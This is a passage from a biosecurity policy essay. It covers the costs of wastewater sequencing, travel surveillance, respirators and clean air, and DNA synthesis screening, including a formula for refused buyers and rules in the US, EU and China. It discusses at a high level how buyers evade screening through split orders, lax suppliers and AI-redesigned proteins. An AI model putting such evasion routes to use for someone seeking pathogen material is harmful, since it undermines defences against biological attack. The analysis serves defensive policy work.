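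AI has so far helped most with checking flagged reads. SecureBio (2026) gives frontier models these reads, a search tool for genetic databases and a set of written criteria, and the models settle the clear-cut cases. This has cut the work of human reviewers by about 80%, at a time when the growing volume of data was about to overwhelm them, but it doesn't show that anyone has detected an outbreak sooner. British health officials also use AI tools to predict which bird flu strains might jump to humans, and the British military's laboratory is paying for new ones that recognise engineered organisms. None of these tools can find a virus if the sequencing machine hasn't read any of its fragments.

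### How rare an infection can sequencing find?

Only about one in 10,000 sequences from American city wastewater comes from a human virus. Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewer. A laboratory therefore has to pay for an enormous number of sequences to get a few useful ones.

In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) estimated how much sequencing a single site needs to collect 100 reads of a virus before a given share of the population has been infected, and what that costs per year. They first took data from four earlier wastewater studies and worked out how common 11 viruses had been among the local people at the time. They used this to estimate what share of reads a virus contributes when 1% of the population catches it in a week, and based the sequencing calculation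 on that share.

| Study supplying the data | Norovirus, by 1% infected | Norovirus, by 0.01% | SARS-CoV-2, by 1% | SARS-CoV-2, by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crits-Christoph | $86,800 | $144,000 | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Rothman | $52,200 | $141,000 | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Spurbeck | $141,000 | $5.91 million | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

(In a city of a million people, 1% is 10,000 infections and 0.01% is 100.)

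Norovirus is cheap to find in sewage because it infects the gut. For SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, the cost of finding the same outbreak can vary several hundredfold depending on the sewer and the laboratory's methods. Anyone planning a monitoring system could therefore save more by choosing good sites and methods than by waiting for sequencing prices to fall.

Laboratories can also use a capture panel, a set of molecular probes that pull chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. With a panel for about 40 respiratory viruses, the cost of finding SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% fell to $69,100 with the Crits-Christoph data and $287,000 with Rothman's. But the panel may make it harder to find viruses that aren't on its list, and finding those is the main reason to use metagenomics. Influenza didn't appear in the ordinary data from any of the four studies, so those data can't be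 used to estimate how much sequencing it needs.

The largest working system of this kind in the United States is CASPER, a network of SecureBio and university laboratories. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites that serve 13 million people, about 4% of Americans. Each sample gets roughly a billion read pairs. That is enough to detect a virus like SARS-CoV-2 once roughly 1% of the local population has caught it, by Grimm and colleagues' estimates for the two better studies. CASPER may do better, because its samples contain several times as much human virus as those in the older studies.

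The network once picked up measles when there was only one known patient among more than a million people, and it has detected measles 21 times in total. SecureBio cautions that it can't tell how sensitive the network is until it knows how many cases the network missed. Measles is also easier to detect than a new virus, since a handful of sequencing reads is enough to recognise a known genome.

Measuring how much of a virus is present is harder than detecting it. Justen and colleagues found that CASPER's data follow PCR and clinical trends for COVID-19, flu and another common respiratory virus. But according to a review on PREreview, PCR readings explained less than half of the variation in SARS-CoV-2 counts in a similar project with 78 weekly samples, and the method's likely cost may keep public health laboratories from adopting it. A philanthropic funder currently pays for much of the work.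 In 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory received $3.03 million to expand to three large sequencing runs a week.

For severe diseases, hospitals may be just as sensitive. Suppose one infection in 50 leads to intensive care ten days later, and infections double every five days. By the time the first such patient arrives, the country will have had about 200 infections, and a hospital that sequences the patient's sample could find the virus then. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a yearly progress report, counts 18 hospital sites setting up metagenomic testing for severe respiratory illness. This testing identifies the cause in seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests. Britain also collects wastewater at 31 sites, but tests it only for 12 listed pathogens.

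### What earlier detection is worth in days

While an outbreak grows exponentially, its size after *t* days is proportional to 2^(*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time it takes to double. A system that detects it at 1/*k* of the former number of infections therefore gains

*T* × log₂(*k*) days

A country that improves its sensitivity eightfold detects an outbreak three doublings earlier, which is 15 days if cases double every five days.

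| Improvement in sensitivity (*k*) | Doubling every 3 days | Every 5 days | Every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| 8 times | 9 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| 13 times | 11 days | 19 days | 37 days |
| 100 times | 20 days | 33 days | 66 days |

Based on the Crits-Christoph data, lowering the detection threshold from 1% to 0.01% costs another $1.8 million a year per site and gives about a month's more warning if infections double every five days. That looks cheap beside the cost of a pandemic. But the same spending gives less warning of a faster outbreak, which also leaves less time to respond.

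Each day of delay in the laboratory cancels a day of these gains. CASPER's fastest result so far took seven days from sample to notification, long enough for an outbreak that doubles every five days to grow 2.6-fold. SecureBio thinks it could cut this to three days with much more funding. Saving those four days would help as much as making the test 1.7 times as sensitive. Sampling only once a week also adds an average delay of three or four days before collection.

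### What a country can learn from its own arrivals

One country can test travellers at its own border, as the United States does. According to *US Air Travel Biosurveillance Program Surpasses 1 Million Participants* (2026), volunteers at selected airports take two nasal swabs and fill in a short survey. The laboratory pools one swab with other people's and tests the pool by PCR. If the pool is positive, the laboratory tests the individual swabs and sequences the positive ones. An older diagram, CDC's *Traveler-based SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Overview*, shows pools of 5 to 25 swabs, with PCR on the second day.

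By January 2026 a million travellers had taken part, and the programme had analysed more than 2,600 samples of aircraft wastewater. It published the first two sequences of a new flu variant, H3N2 subclade K, seven days before the next sequence appeared (CDC, 2026). Jim O'Neill, then the CDC's acting director, praised tools that the country runs "without reliance on unaccountable global bureaucracies".

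Swabbing travellers works without any other country's permission, but the laboratory tests the pooled swabs by PCR first and sequences only the positive pools. If nobody has a test for a virus, its pool comes back negative and is never sequenced, so the method is much better at finding new variants of known viruses than new viruses. Participation is also anonymous, which probably helps recruitment but makes it hard to find an infected traveller again.

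Aircraft waste is a promising place to use metagenomics. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, compared pooled waste from planes at Boston's airport with the city's sewage. Human viruses were typically about 13 times as abundant in the aircraft waste, apparently because it contained fewer sewer bacteria. If one person in 1,000 has COVID-19, sequencing enough to find the virus costs about $1,000 for city sewage and $75 for aircraft waste.

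The comparison covers only four days at one airport, and an aircraft sample contains waste from far fewer people. If a sample represents 2,000 travellers, the chance that it includes at least one infected person is 86% when one in 1,000 travellers is infected, but only 18% when one in 10,000 is. If nobody on the planes was carrying the virus, more sequencing won't find it.

Air sampling also gives little information about whether infections are rising when nearly every sample is positive. In *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports*, O'Connor (2026) reports that 98.3% of air samples contained SARS-CoV-2. Influenza appeared in 17.2% of samples, and its air results closely followed national clinical data.

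### When the country of origin stays silent

A country that relies on its own arrivals has to wait until infected people travel. Imagine an outbreak in a foreign region of 20 million people, 2,000 of whom fly in every day. The receiving country swabs a tenth of them, and travellers are as likely to be infected as anyone else. With infections doubling every five days, the country can expect to have collected one infected swab by the time about 14,000 people in the region are infected at once. Local doctors might have noticed something at 200. The difference is six doublings, or about a month. (These numbers are invented, and a region with fewer flights would give even less warning.)

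A government that reports an outbreak openly can save other countries a month's delay in learning of it. Uganda detected its 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola, in six days and notified the authorities in less than one day, according to the Pandora Report (2026).

Allies can recover part of the lost time by pooling results. If ten countries that each receive the same traffic from that region swab arriving travelers and share the results, they can expect the first infected swab when about 1,400 people there are infected, roughly 17 days sooner than one country alone. They don't need the region's government to cooperate. But an attacker may release a pathogen inside the country, or in several countries at once, and border sampling would then detect it no earlier than hospitals and sewage testing.

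Besides causing delay, withheld data can keep a country from identifying a virus it has already found. In January 2020 a Thai laboratory found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan and worked out part of its genome within a day or so. The Associated Press reported later that year that the scientists couldn't confirm it was the Wuhan virus, because China hadn't yet published a sequence to compare it with. A Chinese team published one on 11 January, and within two days the American company Moderna had settled on the sequence for its vaccine. The Thai team had found the virus without China's help, but countries that hadn't yet seen a case needed the published genome to begin work on tests and vaccines.

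Foreign data also improve routine surveillance. After the missed measles case in Wisconsin, officials released a modified procedure that was better at finding the foreign genotype, and CDC recommended supporting such tests with publicly available genomes. In November 2025, CASPER found an unusual mumps virus downstream of an international airport. It exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated traveller. Without that strain's genome on file, the virus would have looked like an unexplained new variant.

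The World Health Organization's members are still negotiating a system for sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them, such as vaccines. A country that is good at sequencing can manage without such a system once the virus has arrived, because it can sequence samples from its own patients. But without other countries' cooperation, it can't get their weeks of data on who falls ill, how badly, and what helps.

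### An alarm is useful only if somebody can respond

Suppose a country detects an outbreak at 100 infections and does nothing until a vaccine is ready 100 days later, which is the target governments and companies have set for vaccines, drugs and tests in the 100 Days Mission. If infections double every five days, they would double 20 times in that period, from 100 to about 100 million. Detecting the outbreak 15 days earlier would cut this by a factor of eight, to about 13 million. If the country instead slowed the spread so that infections doubled every 25 days, 100 infections would grow to only 1,600.

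AI might save some of the 100 days. The UK Government credits a Cambridge team with the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, which is intended to protect against whole families of viruses. But trials and manufacturing still take time, and an attacker could choose a pathogen from a family no one has prepared for.

A laboratory that has a pathogen's genome can quickly design a PCR test for it. Tests can show who should stay at home, but only if there are enough of them. Britain is commissioning a laboratory that should handle 13,000 samples in eight hours. Even working around the clock, it would need almost five years to test everyone in the country once, so it is better suited to small outbreaks. The government also wants British firms to make cheap home tests.

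### Defences that don't depend on the pathogen

Vaccines, drugs and tests all require knowing what the pathogen is. Snyder-Beattie (2025), in *The four pillars*, argues that a country should also prepare defences that work without this knowledge. He doubts that anyone can list every possible biological weapon in advance. The Soviet programme, for example, tried to combine smallpox with Ebola and bred antibiotic-resistant plague. Controls on DNA orders may stop some attackers, but a country also needs defences that work if prevention fails.

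His four pillars are protective equipment, cleaner buildings, early detection and rapid medical countermeasures. The argument for the first two is that an attacker can redesign a virus so that a vaccine no longer works, but the virus still has to enter somebody's body. Clean water and food safety have blocked most other routes in rich countries, so air is the main one left. A filter removes particles by their physical properties, so changing a virus's genes won't help it get through.

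Protection factors measure how much the equipment reduces what its wearer inhales. A factor of 100 means that 1% gets in.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Reusable rubber half-mask (elastomeric respirator) | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 |
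| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 |

Snyder-Beattie prefers the elastomeric respirator. Its filters can last six months in use, and it keeps for more than ten years in storage. If it also filters exhaled air, transmission between two wearers falls by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. He thinks this might be enough to stop even the worst virus that spreads between people.

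A country wouldn't need a respirator for everyone. Studies he cites suggest that between 12 and 45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running while the rest stayed in. At $50 each, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion, less than one B-2 bomber. His more ambitious target, 30 million by the end of 2027 for under $500 million, requires a price below $17 each. That may be possible, since some overseas makers already claim to produce them for less than $5.

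Cleaner air protects even people who aren't wearing protective equipment. Filters and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs, remove live virus from a room much as fresh air does. If ventilation replaces a room's air twice an hour and filters add the equivalent of six more air changes, the virus in well-mixed air falls to a quarter. If 80% of infections happened in such rooms, this would cut total transmission by 60%, enough to end an outbreak in which each case had been infecting two others. Cleaner air would help less between people talking face to face. Snyder-Beattie also wants tests of triethylene glycol, an industrial vapour that seems to kill airborne pathogens and to be safe to breathe. American factories already make enough of it to treat all the country's industrial floorspace.

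RAND, an American research organisation, reached a similar view after studying three imaginary pandemics: one that spreads fast, one that spreads silently, and one that persists in the environment. It thinks single governments, and possibly philanthropists, could make the necessary investments. The environmental case is by far the hardest, because people can't wear masks forever and clean rooms are harder to maintain when the pathogen is in the dust outside. Snyder-Beattie is less confident about this case, and calls the idea of turning ordinary homes into clean rooms with household materials speculative.

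### Would people use them, and would they be ready?

Taking a respirator off even briefly greatly reduces its protection. If a worker removes hers for 5% of her time among infected people, she inhales about 6% of what she would without it, and her protection factor drops from 100 to 17. If two colleagues do this at different times, one mask is always on and their combined factor is still about 900, but it falls to about 20 if they take their masks off together at lunch. Workers therefore need clean places to eat and sleep as well as stockpiled filters, and they need practice in getting a good seal.

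Snyder-Beattie assumes that people will wear respirators properly when infection means certain death. That is reasonable, but a deadly pandemic may not look deadly in its first weeks, and if symptoms appear late, people have little reason to wear a respirator at all. Detection is meant to warn them, but they would have to believe a warning based on a few hundred sequencing reads from a sewer. In a pandemic that kills one person in 200, many would probably refuse to wear respirators. Air cleaning requires no action from the people in a room, but the owners of millions of buildings would have to install it beforehand.

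Lack of readiness is the stronger objection. According to a biodefence report on The Republic of Agora (2026), every American administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats, and none has been fully funded or carried out. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes nearly 30 years of "boom-and-bust" interest from the White House. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* argues that the federal body in charge of medical countermeasures has spent most of its budget on drugs and vaccines for one disease at a time, and is poorly equipped to buy air filters or respirators.

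Rivals do not cause these failures and a treaty would not fix them, but the failures affect what a government should buy while it is interested in pandemic preparedness. A respirator bought then can still protect a nurse ten years later, whereas a sequencing programme stops giving warnings within weeks of losing its funding.

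## Does DNA synthesis screening work if some suppliers do not screen?

Synthesis screening, the checking of orders for custom DNA and RNA, comes earlier than sewage tests and respirators, which help once a pathogen is spreading. A virus is little more than a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, so somebody who can buy the code may not need a natural sample. Microbiologists spent $300,000 building the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002, and the material would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, wrote the strategy. They assessed more than 200 other points at which a government might stop someone from making a pathogen, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthesis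 screening.

Screening needs nearly all suppliers to take part, because a customer refused by one can go to another. The protection that partial screening gives depends on what happens to customers after they are refused.

### What a supplier checks

Software first compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that suppliers compare both the DNA and the protein it codes for. Different DNA sequences can code for the same protein, so comparing proteins can catch matches that comparing DNA misses. Under the usual "best match" rule, the software flags an order if its closest match in a large database is a sequence of concern, and otherwise clears it. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this as a limited way of ruling out danger,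 because it works only for known threats and their close variants.

The comparison also raises false alarms, because dangerous organisms have many harmless genes, many of which closely resemble genes in harmless relatives. In one test of BLAST, the standard program for such comparisons, an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to a sequence of concern, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

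Somebody has to judge what a flagged sequence would do, because a toxin gene may be usable as a weapon but a gene that a plague bacterium uses to digest sugar is not. No government has said in enough detail which sequences count as dangerous, so suppliers use different databases and reach different conclusions about the same order. An industry consortium has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk to give regulators a common standard.

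The supplier then checks that the customer's institution exists, that the customer works there, and that the order makes sense for their research. Staff look at publications, affiliations and sanctions lists. American health officials also recommend verifying the final recipient and recording each transfer of a sequence of concern (ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*). If the supplier isn't satisfied, it refuses the order and, ideally, reports it to the authorities. Records matter even when the supplier notices nothing, since investigators may later need to find out who bought a sequence.

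Comparing sequences is cheap, and free tools exist. Checking customers used to be the expensive part, but IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18 and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, the check used to add 7 to 20% to the price and now adds less than 2%.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, asks the government to regulate his industry because suppliers that screen can lose orders to those that don't.

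### When AI redesigns the sequence

Comparing orders with known threats catches a dangerous order only if it resembles one of those threats. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested this with open-source AI that redesigns proteins. Such tools change many of a protein's building blocks in a way meant to preserve what the protein does. Working only on computers, the team produced variants of dangerous proteins, and thousands got past the screening software.

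The team and the software's makers then developed patches, which the makers released before the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025 (Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*). The patched tools flagged 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

A variant that gets past the screening software isn't necessarily dangerous. When researchers redesigned harmless proteins with the AI tools of the time and made them in a laboratory, the proteins didn't reliably keep their function. This is reassuring, though the tools are improving.

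In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), much the same team cut 5,505 sequences, nearly all of them redesigned, into about 700,000 fragments and tested four repaired tools on them. Two tools worked well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

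A supplier's choice of screening software matters a good deal. On sequences 50 nucleotides long, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 means that every answer is right and 0 is no better than chance. If a test had equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, and a tool did equally well on both, a score of 0.5 would mean it was right 75% of the time, and 0.8 would mean 90%.

The team used only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length, so the results show how well the tools detect those sequences after they are cut, not how many redesigned sequences escape detection altogether. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell screening software or DNA. They know these tools well, but outsiders must request the data, which the team withholds for security reasons.

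Wittmann and colleagues expect such tools to fail if AI learns to design working proteins that hardly resemble any known one. They think current models mostly can't do this. Software that predicts a sequence's function directly would help, but none is ready for suppliers to use, and a short fragment may not contain enough information for such a prediction.

### Split orders and machines on the bench

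A buyer might split a sequence among several suppliers, rather than disguise it, so that none of them sees the whole. Suppliers can detect this only by pooling information about their orders, which works less well when fewer of them take part. If half of all suppliers share data and a buyer sends two parts to two suppliers at random, both parts will appear in the shared data about a quarter of the time. If 80% share data, the figure rises to about 64%.

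Short fragments make screening harder because it is more difficult to tell what each one is for, and up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in November, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, that new ways of assembling genomes from short pieces had made gene-length screening insufficient by itself. They work at Sentinel Bio and have promoted screening for years, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. They also accept that screening may one day become too weak to remain a priority.

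Benchtop synthesizers print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, without going through a supplier. Few laboratories have one so far, and the machines are much less capable than a commercial supplier, but they are getting better at making long sequences. Manufacturers can build screening into new machines, and IFP says that modern cryptography allows this even without an internet connection. Adding screening is far easier before thousands of machines have been sold than after. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on the problem.

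### If a refused buyer tries again

Suppose that a share *c* of suppliers screens perfectly, and that a buyer with a dangerous order picks a supplier at random. With probability 1 − *c*, the supplier doesn't screen and the buyer gets the material. Otherwise the supplier refuses. Each refusal leads to the buyer's capture with probability *d*, and a buyer who stays free tries again. The chance *P* of eventually succeeding is then

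*P* = (1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *d*)*P*

because a buyer who escapes capture after a refusal is back at the start. Solving for *P* gives

*P* = (1 − *c*) / (1 − *c*(1 − *d*))

| Share of suppliers that screen (*c*) | No refusals lead to capture (*d* = 0) | One in ten (*d* = 0.1) | One in four (*d* = 0.25) | One in two (*d* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 98% | 94% | 89% |
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 80% | 67% |
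| 80% | 100% | 71% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 100% | 53% | 31% | 18% |
| 95% | 100% | 34% | 17% | 10% |

If a refusal has no consequences, screening only delays a buyer who keeps trying, even when 95% of suppliers screen. But if half of all refusals lead to the buyer's capture, screening by 80% of suppliers stops two in three buyers.

The buyer's odds of success against capture are (1 − *c*) to *cd*, so doubling *d* halves them. With 80% coverage and a one-in-four chance of capture after each refusal, the buyer has a 50% chance of success. Doubling the chance of capture lowers that to 33%, and halving the number of suppliers that don't screen lowers it to 31%. Better reporting can therefore help about as much as persuading half of the remaining suppliers to screen, and a government may find it easier because it controls its own police. But reporting can't make up for low coverage. Even if every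 refusal led to capture, a buyer facing 80% coverage would have a one-in-five chance of succeeding at the first attempt.

IFP worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande on a more detailed model with the same structure, which also includes buyers who give up before ordering and screening that sometimes fails. In this model, going from 10 to 20% coverage achieves almost nothing, while the benefit rises quickly beyond 50 or 60%. The simple formula shows a similar pattern. With *d* at 0.5, going from 10 to 20% lowers the buyer's chance by only 6 percentage points, compared with 15 for going from 80 to 90%.

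None of this establishes the value of *d* in practice. I would be surprised if it were close to 0.5 today, because many suppliers have no duty to tell anyone when they refuse an order. False alarms probably lower it further. Suppose that suppliers receive a million orders a year, software flags 1% of them, and one flagged order is malicious. If every flag goes to the police, they get 10,000 reports and may never properly investigate the malicious order. If suppliers first check the customers and clear 99% of the harmless orders, the police get about 100 reports.

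### A buyer who knows where to go

The formula assumes that the buyer chooses a supplier blindly, but a buyer who knows of a lax one will always succeed. With 80% coverage and *d* at 0.5, a 30% chance that the buyer knows of one raises the overall chance of success from 33% to 53%. In this example, raising coverage to 95% would lower that to 37%, while keeping coverage at 80% and hiding the lax suppliers completely would lower it slightly further, to 33%.

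This is why IFP opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, even though being listed would be good advertising. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had a transmitter, and car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one.

The comparison is too optimistic. Even if only 2% of cars have transmitters, a professional thief who steals 100 cars has an 87% chance of taking at least one that does. Somebody planning a biological attack may need only a few purchases, and can spend months choosing where to make them. It is also easier to find out which suppliers screen than it was to find out which cars had transmitters, because customers notice when a company asks no questions. The analogy is more useful for tracing after the fact. Police could follow a stolen car, and order records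 might similarly deter a buyer who could get the material but doesn't want investigators to trace it afterwards.

### How many suppliers screen now?

The share of suppliers that screen matters more than the share of capacity they represent, because a buyer who needs one small order can choose a small firm as easily as a large one. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, says that firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity screen voluntarily. Both figures can be true, since a few large firms make most of the DNA and some small ones may screen without announcing it.

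Firms that screen don't always do it well. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen. Together, the fragments were enough to reconstruct the virus's genome. Experts have disagreed about the test's methods. IFP says that several unpublished studies support the general finding. However, its authors helped with one of those studies, and outsiders can't examine any of them.

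Sentinel Bio has set four targets for 2030:

- More than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers.
- A bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.
- Legitimate customers can still buy genetic material cheaply and with little trouble.
- In realistic tests, 90% of suppliers correctly identify sequences of concern.

IFP treats 80% as an ambitious target rather than a threshold at which screening starts to work. If 80% of suppliers screen and nine in ten of those catch a dangerous order, effective coverage is 72%. With *d* at 0.5, the buyer's chance of success is then 44%, compared with 33% if every supplier that screens catches the order. None of the targets sets a figure for reports or arrests, which is a strange omission given how much depends on them. Monrad and colleagues now describe passing warnings to the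 police as increasingly crucial, though, and want to develop ways of doing it.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Governments long left screening to the industry. Since 2024 several have begun to write rules, and most of these are still proposals.

| Place | Measure | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Issued 5 November 2026, full force in October 2027 | Federally funded buyers must use certified suppliers |
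| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Pending in Congress | The Senate bill covers anyone selling DNA or synthesizers to people in the US |
| European Union | European Biotech Act | Proposed December 2025 | Screening, reports of suspicious transactions, and screening built into benchtop machines |
| United Kingdom | 2024 screening guidance | Voluntary | Checks on orders and customers, including for benchtop machines |
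| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Proposed | Approval of suppliers, with offences for breaking the rules |
| China | None specific to screening | No national mandate | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

An international standard, ISO 20688-2, also sets out how to screen, but countries don't have to adopt it. The British government has named mandatory screening as a priority.

NSTM-6 replaces a 2024 American framework that also applied to federally funded research but let suppliers vouch for themselves. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, explains the new policy. To be certified, a supplier must run orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check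 customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards and test both the services and the suppliers with mock orders. A researcher who breaks the rules when buying DNA can also lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

In terms of the formula, the most important change may be in who reports suspicious orders. The 2024 framework asked suppliers to report them. Under NSTM-6, the screening services also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which should raise *d* if investigators can keep up with the reports.

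Certifying suppliers that screen could make lax ones easier to find. Honest buyers need to know which suppliers are certified, and a dishonest buyer could use the same information to avoid those suppliers. This problem is limited as long as some uncertified suppliers also screen, because a dishonest buyer who orders from one of them could still be reported.

The policy's main weakness is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from whomever they like. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives the reactions of three American experts. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about split orders of short fragments. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the benchtop rules cover only new machines, and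 that people can modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA.

Congress could close some of these gaps. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would apply whether or not the buyer has federal funding. Suppliers would have to check customers, send order data to a shared system for detecting split orders, and undergo test orders at random intervals. Penalties for breaking the rules could reach $750,000 for a company and $500,000 for an individual. NTI wants lawmakers to merge the bill with H.R. 10197, its bipartisan House counterpart, and pass the result early in the next Congress.

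Mandatory screening has unusually wide support. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and the leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for it (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

### Can a large market spread screening abroad?

A government's direct power over suppliers mostly ends at its border. IFP estimates that there are about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. The table below applies the formula to these shares, assuming that half of all refusals lead to capture.

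| Whose suppliers all screen, if nobody else's do | Coverage | Buyer's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 86% |
| United States and EU | 36% | 78% |
| Every country except China | 67% | 50% |
| United States, EU and China | 69% | 47% |

Therefore, if an American mandate reached only American suppliers, a determined buyer would still have a good chance of finding a supplier that does not screen. But a state can also regulate what its residents buy. S. 3741 would cover foreign companies that sell to people in the United States, which would have to comply to keep those customers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that such rules could spread screening worldwide through economic incentives, without multilateral diplomacy.

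A little evidence suggests that American grant conditions can lead foreign suppliers to screen. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers could qualify for American research grants only if their supplier screened. That is one company, and it was responding to the weaker 2024 rules. Indian firms that sell to foreign laboratories may have a similar reason to comply.

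Whether a supplier complies depends on what share of its sales goes to the regulated market. Suppose, using invented figures, that a foreign company makes a 20% profit on its sales and that screening every order would cost 2% of sales. Giving up its American customers would cost it 20% of what they spend, so screening is worthwhile if they account for more than 10% of sales. If its profit is only 5%, they have to account for more than 40%. The companies that comply will be the large exporters, many of which already screen. A small supplier that sells only at home has no reason to change, and it would suit a buyer looking for lax screening.

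A company might also screen only its American orders. That would cost it less and satisfy its American customers, but an attacker could still place an order from another country. NSTM-6 doesn't require a supplier to screen private customers, even in the United States. The Senate bill doesn't explicitly limit the screening duty to American orders, but NTI wants the final law to explicitly cover sales to foreign customers.

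American policy partly works against this approach. A December 2025 law directs the intelligence agencies to avoid certain Chinese suppliers when buying products made with synthetic DNA or RNA (Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 3334e–1*). The agencies are a small part of the market, and they have other reasons to be careful about their suppliers. But if the United States extended such bans to ordinary laboratories, Chinese suppliers would lose their commercial reason to meet American standards.

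Making screening a condition of market access has the least effect in countries that buy and sell little abroad. Researchers in 15 African countries told interviewers that their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues think suppliers there may give up if regulators demand the most advanced methods from the start, and recommend beginning with basic checks. A rich country or a foundation can help by paying for the tools. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva non-profit, already offers open-source screening software, which suppliers can install without any government signing an agreement. But if a supplier refuses an order and tells nobody, the buyer can try another supplier.

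### The case for working with China

Sentinel Bio's target of 80% coverage cannot be met without Chinese suppliers. By IFP's count, coverage would be 67% if every gene-length supplier outside China screened, so reaching 80% would also require about two in five of those in China to screen. ChinaTalk puts China's share of suppliers at about 34%, close to the 33% implied by IFP's count.

Two of the largest Chinese suppliers, BGI and GenScript, already belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders. Parts of China's Biosecurity Law could plausibly support a screening mandate. ChinaTalk argues that China has its own reasons to go further, because its leaders don't want another pandemic to start there and because many Chinese AI models are open-weight and hard to safeguard, which makes checks on physical DNA more important. China also already verifies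 the identity of most of its population, which could make customer checks easier.

ChinaTalk proposes putting screening on the agenda of AI talks between the two countries. It distinguishes "contingent cooperation", such as arms control, from "demonstrated cooperation", in which each side does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other that it has. Screening can be demonstrated cooperation because a country that screens while its rival doesn't is no worse off militarily, and its own suppliers at least stop filling dangerous orders.

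How much a country gains by going first is less clear. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, or a net £150 million a year over 20 years. That must depend heavily on how much a British mandate would reduce pandemic risk, which could be only a little if an attacker can order from abroad. But the mandate would also cost little, so it wouldn't have to prevent much to be worthwhile.

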